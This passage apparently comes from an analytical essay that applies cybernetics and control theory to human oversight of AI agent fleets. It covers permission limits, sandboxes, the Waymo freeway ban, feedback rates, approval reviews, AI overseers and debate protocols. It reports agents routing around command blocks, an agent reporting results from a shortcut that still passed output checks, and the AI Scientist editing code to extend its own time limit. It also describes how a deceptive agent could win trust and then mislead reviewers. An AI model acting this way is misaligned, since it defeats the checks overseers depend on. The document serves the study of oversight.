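| None | 0 | 4,096 | 0 |
| Never use one named operation | 2 | 3,072 | 42 |
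| Stay in one named folder | 4 | 256 | 400 |
| Both | 6 | 192 | 442 |

Naming the folder takes four bits once and removes four bits from every later action, or 400,000 bits over 100,000 actions. As with the thermostat, the person supplies only part of this reduction. The operating system checks each action against the rule, using a mechanism its developers built. The figures in the table also assume that the software already offers these kinds of rule, so the person only has to fill in a name.

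The folder rule still saves the person nothing if every action in the other 15 folders would have been harmless.

### Forbidding actions and forbidding outcomes

The table's rule against one operation, "delete", works only if it covers every way of deleting, and software often has many ways to do the same thing. For example, Claude Code lets a user block commands that begin with "rm", the usual Unix command for deleting files, but other commands can delete files too. The next table compares that rule with a sandbox that makes the folder read-only.

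| Way to destroy a file's contents | Rule against "rm" | Read-only folder |
|---|---|---|
| The "rm" command | Blocked | Blocked |
| A search command with a delete option | Not blocked | Blocked |
| A short Python script | Not blocked | Blocked |
| Overwriting the file with an empty one | Not blocked | Blocked |

An agent can get round the first rule without being malicious. If a capable agent is trying to clear disk space and the usual command fails, it may try another. In Ashby's game, an outcome disappears only when the player has lost every move that leads to it. If an agent has 20 ways to delete a file and a rule blocks 19, it can still delete the file. More capable agents will tend to find more of these ways, so the same list of forbidden actions may get weaker with each new model.

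A list of permitted actions avoids this problem, because anything the list leaves out is blocked. But an agent can combine permitted actions. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* observes that an agent may have more variety with a small set of tools it can combine flexibly than with a larger set it uses rigidly. Even a list with one entry, "run Python", permits nearly everything a computer can do.

The read-only folder does better because it limits an outcome, the loss of a file, however the agent might cause it. Outcome limits also leave the agent more freedom. If 20 of an agent's 1,000 possible actions would destroy a file, an outcome limit removes only those 20, while an action limit broad enough to be sure of including them might remove 300.

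To enforce a limit on actions, a person or machine has to recognise the action before it takes place, which can be as simple as comparing the first few letters of a command with a list. A limit on outcomes requires them to recognise the outcome in time to prevent it. This is easy for files, because every change to a file passes through the operating system, and fairly easy for money if every payment goes through one account. It is hard for a limit such as "don't mislead customers", because misleading statements don't all pass through a single point, and the customer may take months to notice.

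Even a spending limit has to apply at the right point. If each of 950 agents may spend £100, together they can spend £95,000. A cap of £1,000 per payment doesn't stop one agent from making fifty payments of £900. Only a cap on the shared account limits total spending, and even that doesn't stop an agent from signing a contract that commits the company to pay next year.

### What limits cost an agent

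Limits reduce the variety agents need to handle their own disturbances. An agent that knows what is wrong still can't fix it if the necessary response is forbidden. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* requires an agent's possible outputs and its internal states each to have at least as much variety as its environment. This is again the stronger version of the law, which overstates the requirement, but agents do need more variety in more varied environments.

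Suppose an agent meets 64 equally common kinds of disturbance, has 64 responses, and needs a different one for each kind. If a rule removes 16 responses, the agent has no suitable response to a quarter of the disturbances. With 1,000 disturbances a day, it will either mishandle 250 or pass them to a person. A limit that people introduced to reduce their work may therefore increase it. Fewer disturbances are left without a suitable response when one response can stand in for another, and none are if the remaining 48 responses include an acceptable one for every disturbance.

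In return, the person gets predictability. In the file example, someone checking what the agent may have damaged has to look through one folder instead of 16. How much performance is worth giving up for this depends on how bad the excluded outcomes are. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes its permission tiers as a way "to balance power and safety", which implies that some of each is lost.

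Restricting an agent's domain can impair its performance less than restricting only its responses. If the agent loses 16 responses but also stops receiving the 16 kinds of disturbance that needed them, it can still handle all the disturbances that remain. Other people or systems must then do the excluded work, or it goes undone.

### Waymo leaves the freeways

In November 2026 Waymo, a driverless taxi company, restricted its domain in this way. On November 5 three of its cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic in San Francisco, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned its driverless cars from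 the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere but kept carrying passengers on city streets.

Freeways have no crossings and few pedestrians, and all the traffic on one side goes the same way. These are constraints in Ashby's sense, and they make most freeway driving more uniform than city driving. The November incidents happened where the usual constraints had lapsed, because workers had closed part of the road or police were slowing traffic. A car also has less time to respond to such exceptions at freeway speed.

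The ban on freeway driving replaced a condition that the cars had failed to recognise with one that is much easier to check. A rule against entering construction zones works only if the car can tell that it is approaching one, whereas the map marks which roads are freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) recounts that similar incidents on May 18 had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, but the cars kept entering construction zones. However, the ban also rules out every freeway trip that would have gone well.

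The restriction removed a hazard but didn't make the cars better at recognising one, and city streets also have roadworks and police. California will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the underlying problems, and Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. In those tests the company keeps the difficult disturbances and adds a human regulator to deal with them, instead of removing them as it does for paying passengers.

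### Can organisations afford to keep limits?

Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*, so most of its service could continue without them. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order did not apply. This is some evidence that a company will accept a costly limit voluntarily. But the incidents had just been in the news, and a crash in Phoenix would have damaged Waymo's case in California. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that this was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California that year, so the first had not lasted. A pause of a few weeks is also little evidence of whether a company would keep a limit for ten years while its competitors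 had no such limit.

Some limits bring benefits that offset their restrictions. In one Claude Code mode, commands run inside a sandbox without asking the user, while those that can't run there still need permission. Because the boundary is firm, the agent gets more freedom within it and people have fewer actions to approve. Anthropic, which sells the product, says sandboxing improves both security and productivity. Its reasoning is sound, and companies have no competitive reason to abandon a limit that makes their agents faster.

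Other limits only cost money until they prevent a disaster. Suppose that dropping such a limit lets a company grow 5 per cent a year faster, but adds a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that ruins it. Of 100 companies that drop the limit, about 90 will survive ten years, each 63 per cent larger than it would have been with the limit. Together, the survivors will be nearly one and a half times the size of 100 companies that kept it. If the annual chance of ruin is 10 per cent, only 35 will survive, and together they will be little more than half the size of the 100 that kept the limit. In this example, companies that keep the limit end up larger in total once the chance of ruin is about 5 per cent a year.

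Competition can therefore preserve limits that prevent frequent disasters for the company itself. It tends to remove limits that prevent rare disasters, and those that prevent harm to other people, which the company doesn't count. In those cases, someone outside the market has to change the company's incentives, either by imposing the limit on every competitor or by making it expensive to operate without one. California does the latter through its power over Waymo's permit.

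The same pressure exists inside organisations, where an employee with a deadline may loosen a limit that the employer wants to keep. The University of Vermont's guidance distinguishes rules by whether users can override them. If an administrator denies Claude Code access to a file through a managed permission rule, users can't restore that access, but they can widen what the sandbox allows commands to read. A limit that reduces performance is more likely to last if the people who would gain from loosening it can't.

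Davies argues that the variety of a system and of its regulator will come into balance whether or not anyone plans for it, so organisations can only choose between "the nice way" and "the nasty way". He borrows the idea from Beer, who wanted people to design the balance so that it did as little damage as possible. For agent systems, the nice way might be to withdraw a permission before anything serious happens, and the nasty way to have an accident that shuts the whole system down. Ashby's law doesn't guarantee that either will happen, because a regulator can keep falling short for as long as people tolerate the results. Davies's argument is stronger where those results threaten the organisation's survival than where someone else bears the harm.

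## Correcting from reports: how much is needed and how much people can take in

Limits rule out some errors, but people have to find out about the rest and correct them. They usually rely on reports, such as logs, weekly summaries of work or requests for approval. Ashby's general couldn't take in enough information to regulate completely, but most people don't need to. Control engineers have calculated how much information is needed to keep errors from growing indefinitely, and some very large systems need none.

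### What a bit of feedback is worth

Engineers call control open-loop if the controller acts without looking at the system, and closed-loop if it acts on what it observes. A toaster that runs for two minutes is open-loop, while a thermostat is closed-loop. The physicists Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit on how much looking can help. They gave a fuller account in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, C the action the controller chooses, and ΔH the amount by which control reduces the entropy of the state. Then

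ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

Here ΔH(open) is the largest entropy reduction the controller could achieve without observing the system, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system and the controller. Each bit the controller learns about the system therefore adds at most one bit to the reduction it can achieve.

Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller has to turn it off if it is on. The controller can only flip the switch or leave it alone. If it doesn't look at the lamp, neither choice changes the odds. If it looks, it learns one bit, flips the switch only when the lamp is on, and removes the whole bit of uncertainty. If it relies on a sensor that is wrong one time in ten, it learns only 0.53 bits. The lamp then ends up on one time in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the controller has again removed exactly as many bits as it learned.

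A button that turns the lamp off whatever its state would make the sensor unnecessary. The open-loop term in the formula covers actions like this, which let people correct some faults while knowing almost nothing about them. For example, restoring yesterday's backup repairs damaged files without anyone learning which of a thousand ways an agent damaged them, although it also discards today's good work.

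If no such button exists, the precision of the report limits the precision of the correction. Suppose a warehouse's stock could be anywhere within a range of 1,024 units, and a six-bit report places it in one of 64 bands of 16 units each. A manager who corrects the stock from this report will still be uncertain about it by up to 16 units. Each additional bit in the report would halve that uncertainty.

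People can also waste the information they receive. Suppose a quantity on a manager's dashboard varies randomly around its target, and the reporting errors vary just as much. A manager who corrects by the full amount reported does no better than one who never looks at the dashboard, because the correction replaces the original variation with an equal amount from the reporting errors. Correcting by half the reported amount cuts the variance by half. Touchette and Lloyd show that no correction can do better with a report of this quality, which carries half a bit. More generally, the best fraction to correct is P/(P + N), where P is the variance of the quantity and N is the variance of the reporting errors.

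### How fast the errors grow

The bound so far covers a single correction. Touchette and Lloyd also consider chaotic systems, in which a small uncertainty about the state grows at every step. If the uncertainty doubles at each step and no available action shrinks it, the controller has to learn at least one bit per step to keep it from growing.

The data-rate theorem turns this into a general rule for linear systems, meaning systems in which twice the deviation has twice the effect. Engineers can break such a system into modes, which are patterns of deviation that each grow or shrink by a constant factor per step. Several groups, including Nair and Evans and Tatikonda and Mitter, worked out the lowest rate of feedback that can keep the system stable. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the sizes of the factors, the rate R in bits per step must satisfy

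R > Σ log₂ aᵢ

where the sum includes only the modes that don't shrink, those with aᵢ of at least 1. Nair, Evans and colleagues, in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, explain the rule as a race. Growth enlarges the region in which the state might lie, and each message divides that region into smaller parts. The controller can bring the system to its target only if the division outpaces the growth.

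If a quantity's error doubles at each step, a controller that knows the error to within a range of width 1 will know it only to within a range of width 2 one step later. A one-bit message that identifies the correct half brings the width back to 1. One bit per step therefore keeps the uncertainty constant, and more than one bit per step shrinks it. With one bit every two steps, the range doubles every two steps and is 1,024 times as wide after 20 steps.

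A million quantities need no feedback if each one's error halves at every step without help.

| System | Feedback needed (bits per step) |
|---|---|
| One quantity whose error doubles | More than 1 |
| A million quantities whose errors halve | 0 |
| All 1,000,001 of these together | More than 1 |
| One quantity whose error grows by 1 per cent | More than 0.014 |
| A million such quantities, growing independently | More than 14,355 |

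The required rate of feedback depends on how fast errors grow, and the size of the system matters only if it adds more errors that grow independently. The second part of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* finds that the channel must meet a separate requirement for each unstable mode. A company that doubles its agents may therefore need twice as much feedback if the new agents' mistakes spread, or no more than before if those mistakes stay small.

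This is a weaker goal than removing all uncertainty. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* gives a bound in which any disturbance beyond the corrective channel's capacity shows up in the outcome. If small disturbances kept affecting the million self-correcting quantities, each would always be slightly off target, and nobody could remove all that variation with one bit per step. But none of the errors would grow without limit, which is often all the person in charge needs.

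### Stable but inaccurate

Meeting the minimum rate keeps errors finite, but they may still be very large. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, study a quantity whose error grows by a factor a at each step while new disturbances keep arriving. Suppose each disturbance is at most one unit in either direction, and the controller receives one bit per step, saying only whether the quantity is too high or too low. If a is less than 2, this is enough to keep the error within

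1 / (1 − a/2)

units in the long run, and no other one-bit scheme can guarantee a tighter limit. The limit is 2 units if a is 1, and 4 units if a is 1.5. It rises to 20 units for an a of 1.9 and 200 for an a of 1.99. At exactly 2, one bit per step no longer suffices, and the controller needs at least three possible messages. So a manager who can say only "more" or "less" can control a surprisingly unstable process, but the results get much worse as the growth of errors approaches the most that the feedback can handle.

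A very large shock can also push the quantity so far outside the range the controller expects that corrections sized for that range are useless. Kostina and colleagues therefore use an occasional bit to check whether the quantity is still within the range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and keeps widening the range until it includes the quantity, then resumes normal corrections. Someone who reviews agents every week could likewise sometimes ask whether the usual measures still make sense, since a chart of late deliveries is little help if the agents have started delivering to the wrong country.

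### What the theorem assumes

The basic theorem assumes that the controller knows how the system behaves. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) finds that when the system's parameters are uncertain, the minimum data rate depends on both the size of the uncertainty and how unstable the system is. Few people could say how fast a coding agent's mistakes multiply, and the rate may change when the developer updates the model.

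Agent systems aren't linear either. Nair and colleagues extend the theorem to nonlinear systems, but the rate they derive applies to small deviations near the target. For larger deviations, *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) states that keeping a nonlinear system near a point, keeping it inside a region and stabilising it from any starting state are fundamentally different problems. An accounting agent may notice and fix a single wrong entry, but build on a ledger that is wrong throughout. The theorem is therefore more useful as a guide to what matters than for calculating how many bits a real supervisor needs.

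It also assumes a faithful encoder, which observes the whole state, picks out the most useful bits and sends them without error. Noise on the link makes the task harder than Shannon's capacity suggests. Coding long stretches of a message together can correct transmission errors, but it adds a delay during which an unstable system moves further off target. The first part of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* therefore uses a stricter measure, in which the chance that the receiver still has an old bit wrong must fall fast enough to keep up with that growth. It also proves that over many ordinary noisy links, even the best controller will have extreme errors more often than a bell curve would predict.

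Finally, the controller must act in time. Delaying every message by a fixed number of steps doesn't change the minimum number of messages found by Kostina and colleagues, but it makes the errors larger. An error that doubles at each step grows 1,024-fold during a delay of ten steps.

### About ten bits a second

People supply information slowly. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. One of their examples is an advanced typist, who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second at five characters a word. English is predictable enough that each keystroke carries only about one bit, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely. One of the researchers told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that a typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of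 letters in the next second, which is about 10 bits.

Zheng and Meister find rates of about 10 bits a second for tasks that involve movement, perception and memory. Ashby's general dictates his orders at a similar rate, about eight bits a second. Over an eight-hour day, 10 bits a second comes to 288,000 bits. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, 100 million times as much as the 10 bits, and Zheng and Meister say this ratio remains largely unexplained.

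The estimate counts only distinctions that change the result of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of typing, where pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder doesn't. The existing estimates all come from people who used their natural bodies and fixed interfaces, so a better interface, such as a direct link from brain to computer, might raise the rate. But it would help a supervisor little if they are slow because they need time to decide what to do next, and the paper suggests that this step may speed up less than the connection does.

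The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski dispute how widely the figure applies. They argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which in their view carries most of the information that passes through a person (as reported in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, 2026). Sauerbrei nevertheless called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" (*Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, Case Western Reserve University, 2025). Deciding whether an agent has handled a contract properly is a conscious task, so the objection does little to raise the estimate of how much a supervisor can take in. It may matter more for someone who steers a machine by hand.

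Speech is faster than typing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites a finding that speakers of 17 languages convey about 39 bits a second, because faster languages carry less information per syllable. At that rate, a person listening for eight hours would hear 1.1 million bits. This is about four times the estimate for behaviour, but it still fits the view that conscious thought handles tens of bits a second at most.

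Under the data-rate theorem, even 10 bits a second, or 36,000 bits an hour, could stabilise nearly 36,000 independent errors that each double every hour. No real supervisor comes close to this. The theorem assumes a perfect sensor that sends exactly the bit that matters about each error, but a person supervising agents has to work out from a report which errors exist, which of them matter and what would fix them.

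### Reading what the agents did

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five agents that divide up a task. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read it. Auditing 100 such answers a day would take 50 hours.

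Someone who only wanted to know whether the answer was right could check a list of birthplaces against a map without reading the log. But a correct answer doesn't always mean the agent did the work correctly. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, carry out ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to analyse how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those figures across the group. Its final numbers fell within the permitted margin, so they would have passed a check of the output. When the researchers examined how the agent had reached them, they found that it had used a single fly, whose speed happened to be close to the average, to stand for the whole group.

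In Touchette and Lloyd's terms, the final numbers carried almost no information about this fault, because the right and wrong methods produced nearly the same report. Reading the numbers more carefully would not have helped. A report with a separate average for each fly would have made the shortcut obvious and been only slightly longer.

A good report can also make errors visible without much reading. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to decide from video when a fly's legs were on the ground and when they were swinging forward. The lead researcher began by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The researcher can compare the two lines almost at once and get a useful yes-or-no answer about a long chain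 of calculations without reading the code.

The same plot can miss other errors. Python starts counting at zero and MATLAB at one, so an agent that moves data between them may shift every label by one video frame. The code would still run and the lines would still alternate, so a reviewer would need a different check to catch the error, such as comparing a few labels with the video.

Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can do, can observe what it is doing and can control it. The agent systems they examined tend to offer controls, such as pause buttons and requests for confirmation, but too little information about the system's abilities and actions for people to know when to use them. As a result, a person may take the blame for failures they had no real chance of preventing. Passi and Singh recommend that developers show the few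 signs that reveal important failures, and that organisations give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop the work.

Their evidence is a few detailed cases, so it shows how oversight can fail but not how often. The laboratory staff were testing agents and mostly examined the results after each run. A company's employees would probably look less carefully and might have to decide while the agents were still working.

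People could try to reduce the need for correction by saying more at the start. The laboratory compared short prompts, which gave only the goal, the data and the desired output, with long ones that also supplied intermediate steps and background. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the long prompt but used more computation, so it cost more to run. Writing a long prompt also requires the scientist to foresee what might go wrong, and one team member worried that it could mean doing the agent's thinking for it.

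### What an approval is worth

Many agent systems pause and ask a person to approve certain actions. Each answer carries at most one bit, and usually much less. If one request in 100 is harmful, the uncertainty about whether a given request is harmful is 0.081 bits, and a reviewer's answer can't convey more than that about it.

| Reviewer | Requests approved | Information about harm (bits per request) |
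|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 |
| Rejects one in 100 at random | 99% | 0 |
| Rejects half of the harmful requests and nothing else | 99.5% | 0.035 |
| Rejects all the harmful requests and nothing else | 99% | 0.081 |

The approval rate alone is therefore very weak evidence of the quality of oversight. A reviewer who approves 99 per cent of requests may be catching every harmful request or none of them. An employer could check by slipping in requests that are known to be harmful, with approval having no real effect, and counting how many the reviewer rejects.

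Approvals also show that people lack the time to understand requests, not the capacity to answer them. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each request can answer 2,880 in an eight-hour day. Even if every answer is right, together they convey only 233 bits about harm, less than a thousandth of the 288,000 bits the reviewer could supply. The reviewer spends the rest of the effort working out what each request would do. Ten seconds may be enough to judge "delete this temporary file?", but not a change to a thousand lines of code.

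Reliable agents can make this harder. Passi and Singh point out that people become complacent about systems that nearly always work. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who answers 2,880 a day will see a harmful one about every three and a half days. The reviewer gets very little practice in recognising harm, and approving will nearly always feel right. A more reliable agent may still be safer overall because it makes fewer harmful requests, but the reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of them.

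### When occasional correction is enough

Suppose an error costs £10 at first, and the cost doubles every hour until someone stops it. If the company can absorb a loss of £10,000, it has about ten hours to notice, because ten doublings multiply the cost by 1,024. A daily check would be too late for some errors, but one every eight hours would catch them all. If the cost doubled every minute instead, the company would have ten minutes. In general, an error that starts at size e and grows by a factor a at each step reaches a size E after

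log(E/e) / log(a)

steps. People have to receive the report, understand it and act on it within that time.

Timing is often a stricter limit than the number of bits. Correcting an error that doubles every minute takes little more than one bit a minute, which anyone could supply. But a person who sends the whole day's bits in one message each evening meets the average rate and is still hours too late. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same problem with revising the goals of a fast robot.

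An experiment by Anthropic included both errors that could wait for a weekly report and errors that needed a faster response. In 2025 the company had its model Claude run a small office shop for about a month. As *Regulating AI Agents* recounts, Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. The losses built up slowly, so anyone who compared prices with costs once a week could have spotted the problem and raised the prices. A later version of the system ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, where it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A weekly report would have revealed that the console was missing, but too late to prevent the loss.

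Feedback comes too late for actions that people can't reverse, however much of it there is. People have to set limits that prevent such actions or require approval beforehand. A cap on the value of what the agent could give away would have prevented the loss of the console without any report.

Occasional correction also requires that the report change when something goes wrong. An agent may keep the report from changing without meaning to deceive anyone, as in the fruit fly study. It may also interfere with the mechanism that would have raised the alarm. Passi and Singh cite the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Its users could set a time limit for each experiment. When some experiments exceeded the limit in tests, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A supervisor who relied on the limit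 to flag slow experiments might have received no warning.

Dishonest reports are harder still to use. In Touchette and Lloyd's example of a faulty sensor, one that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, provided the controller knows this and does the opposite. A sensor that is wrong half the time supplies no information. A deceptive agent could do more harm than either by reporting accurately on minor matters to gain people's trust, then lying about the few that matter most. More reports from the same agent don't solve this. Passi and Singh also warn against relying on an agent's own account of why it acted, since these accounts can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. People need a source that the agent can't influence, such as a bank's record of payments, or other AI systems that check the reports, if those systems are honest.

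Occasional correction can therefore work well for a large agent system if its errors grow slowly, people can undo them, and the reports reveal them. It fails if even one important kind of error doesn't meet all three conditions. Adding agents can also make it fail, by creating more independent errors than people have time to investigate, even if each would be easy to correct by itself.

### What European law asks of overseers

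Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. People must be able to understand such a system, intervene in its operation and override it. An agent that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, while one that answers customers' questions usually doesn't. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

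These requirements correspond closely to the parts of a feedback loop, but a right to intervene doesn't give a person the time or information to use it. *Regulating AI Agents* judges the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, argue that technical standards for Article 14 will have to address the gap in oversight that opens when an agent takes many steps by itself. They also conclude that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts untraceably. Such drift would also violate the data-rate theorem's assumption that the controller knows how the system behaves.

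*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* argues that requisite variety rules out a single audit as the only oversight of a fleet of agents. The data-rate theorem allows a more exact version of this argument. However much one audit reveals, its average rate of feedback falls towards zero over time, so it can't stabilise a system in which some errors keep growing. Yearly audits have a positive rate, but an error that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold between them. A single audit may be enough if all errors die away without help, or if it leads a company to impose a limit that stops errors from growing.

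A continuous log may still lack the information people need. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* describes a firm in which one agent can read confidential documents about a deal, and another can send messages to the firm's traders. Both are allowed to do so, but the confidential information must not reach the traders. A log that lists every action and confirms that each was permitted can't show whether the information reached them. To show that, it would also have to record where the contents of each message came from and which sources were confidential. Similarly, an investigator judging whether human oversight was possible would need to know whether anyone had the authority and enough time to stop an agent, which a log of its actions may not show. The paper predicts that longer logs will help less and less unless they connect actions to this kind of information, and proposes to test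 this by giving three panels of experts the same cases with different kinds of record.

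## AI systems that oversee other AI systems

A language model can read a log in a few seconds that would take a person half an hour. Many proposals for controlling large agent systems therefore add AI overseers, which inspect and correct the agents' work while people supervise the overseers. An AI overseer is a delegated regulator, and the agents' mistakes are the disturbances it has to counteract. It can have far more capacity than a person, but it still depends on the information and permissions people give it.

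Suppose a company's agents issue refunds. Before each refund goes out, an AI overseer receives the customer's message, the company's refund policy and the proposed amount. It can approve the refund, return it to the agent with a reason, or hold it and ask a person. Without the policy, the overseer couldn't tell which refunds break it. If the overseer could only comment on refunds, it would find errors but couldn't prevent them.

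When an AI overseer flags decisions for people to review, their workload depends mostly on its false alarms. Suppose the agents make 100,000 decisions an hour, of which 100 are harmful. The overseer catches 90 of the harmful decisions and misses ten, but it also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, or 999. If people review every flagged decision, at five minutes each, 91 people must be on duty, and they will spend over 90 per cent of their time on false alarms. If the overseer flags only 0.1 per cent of the harmless decisions and still misses ten harmful ones, 16 people are enough.

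People may also want to hear about some things regardless of the overseer's judgment. *The CASE Framework* points to the algedonic channel, which Beer designed for companies. It carries a signal of severity to whoever is accountable, bypassing the layers that might filter it. For refunds, the channel could be an alarm that reaches the finance director whenever the total paid out in an hour doubles.

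### Why checking can take less than doing

One way to find two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 is to divide it by each prime number in turn until one divides it evenly, which happens at the 23rd prime, 83. Checking that 83 × 97 is 8,051 takes one multiplication. Many other tasks are also easier to check than to do, so an overseer can sometimes check work that it could not have done itself, or could have done only with much more effort.

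A checker can supply less information when the agent it oversees knows more about which designs are good. Suppose only one of 1,024 designs is good, and the checker can recognise it. If the agent proposes designs at random, the checker will reject about a thousand of them before accepting one, and its answers will supply about 11 bits in total, slightly more than the ten needed to pick the design directly. If each proposal has an even chance of being the good one, the checker supplies only two bits on average, because the agent's knowledge supplies the rest.

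A finished answer can still be hard to check. A reviewer who wants to confirm that a program has no bugs may have to examine all of it, but can check a report that a particular line fails on a particular input by running that line. This suggests using a second AI system to look for flaws in the first system's work, so that the person only has to judge the flaws it reports.

### Debate between AI systems

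*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system can win only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debating where a person should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing more to say that could change the person's mind. It can be short because it follows a single line of argument and doesn't list everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches and weather. The person has to judge only the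 point where that line ends.

Debate can save a judge a lot of work. For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to 2²⁰ (1,048,576) and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and they continue. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, so the judge only has to do some addition and test whether that number is prime, instead of testing about a million numbers.

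Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, to analyze the limits of this approach. They model the person as a judge that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question.

| What the judge receives | Problems it can settle |
|---|---|
| Only the question | P: problems it can solve itself |
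| Evidence from one AI system | NP: problems whose solutions it can check |
| A debate with polynomially many turns | PSPACE: problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take |

PSPACE includes perfect play in board games with a turn limit, and simulations that run for an exponential number of steps. A limited judge can therefore, in principle, settle questions far beyond its own ability.

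The theorem assumes optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power, who always find the best statement. It also assumes that the judge is right about whatever claim the debate ends on. Outside the theorem, debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say only experiments can establish whether this is true in a given setting.

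"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image, and two AI systems chose which pixels to reveal as they argued for different digits. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. With four, it rose from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent. The judge saw the same number of pixels as it did without debate, but the debaters chose more informative ones. However, the debaters could reveal only true pixel values, whereas a written argument can contain false statements.

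*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs to compute only a polynomial number of steps, where the original debate protocol might need exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a person could check, instead of expanding only the disputed part.

### How few bits the judge needs

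The clearest connection with Ashby's law is in *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), which counts how many bits of a debate the judge must read. The paper represents a yes-or-no question as a circuit of simple gates, each of which turns two input bits into one output bit. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. If she has made a mistake, the other debater, Bob, names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, its output and its two inputs, and checks that one step.

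For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits.

| Gates in the circuit | Bits the judge reads |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 13 |
| About a million | 23 |
| About a billion | 33 |

A computation a thousand times as large therefore requires the judge to read only ten more bits. The total can't be much lower, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge must read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the question.

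This is consistent with the law of requisite variety. Twenty-three bits can't determine the outputs of a million gates, but Alice supplies those outputs and Bob searches them for errors. The judge supplies a rule for who wins and then a verdict of at most one bit. Like Ashby's man who orders a voltage stabiliser from a catalogue, the judge makes a small selection that brings in much more regulation from elsewhere. This works only if the debaters are capable enough, and try hard enough to win, that each would expose the other's lies.

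The count also leaves out what the judge already knows. In the proof, the judge has the whole design of the circuit, so it can tell at once what each gate should do. A person might need years of training to judge one step in a medical argument. At 10 bits a second, a person can read 23 bits in just over two seconds, but may need hours to understand what they refer to.

People couldn't judge a debate about every decision, even at two seconds each. With 100,000 decisions an hour, the judges would have to read 2.3 million bits an hour, which would occupy 64 people. Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. A human judge's verdicts reward the system that wins, and after training, that system can answer without a debate. They also suggest training another model to predict the judge's verdicts, so that people judge only some of the debates. If people judge 10,000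 debates, they supply at most 10,000 bits, which influence millions of later decisions. How well this works depends on whether the system stays as honest after training as it was when people were judging it.

### When nobody can find the flaw

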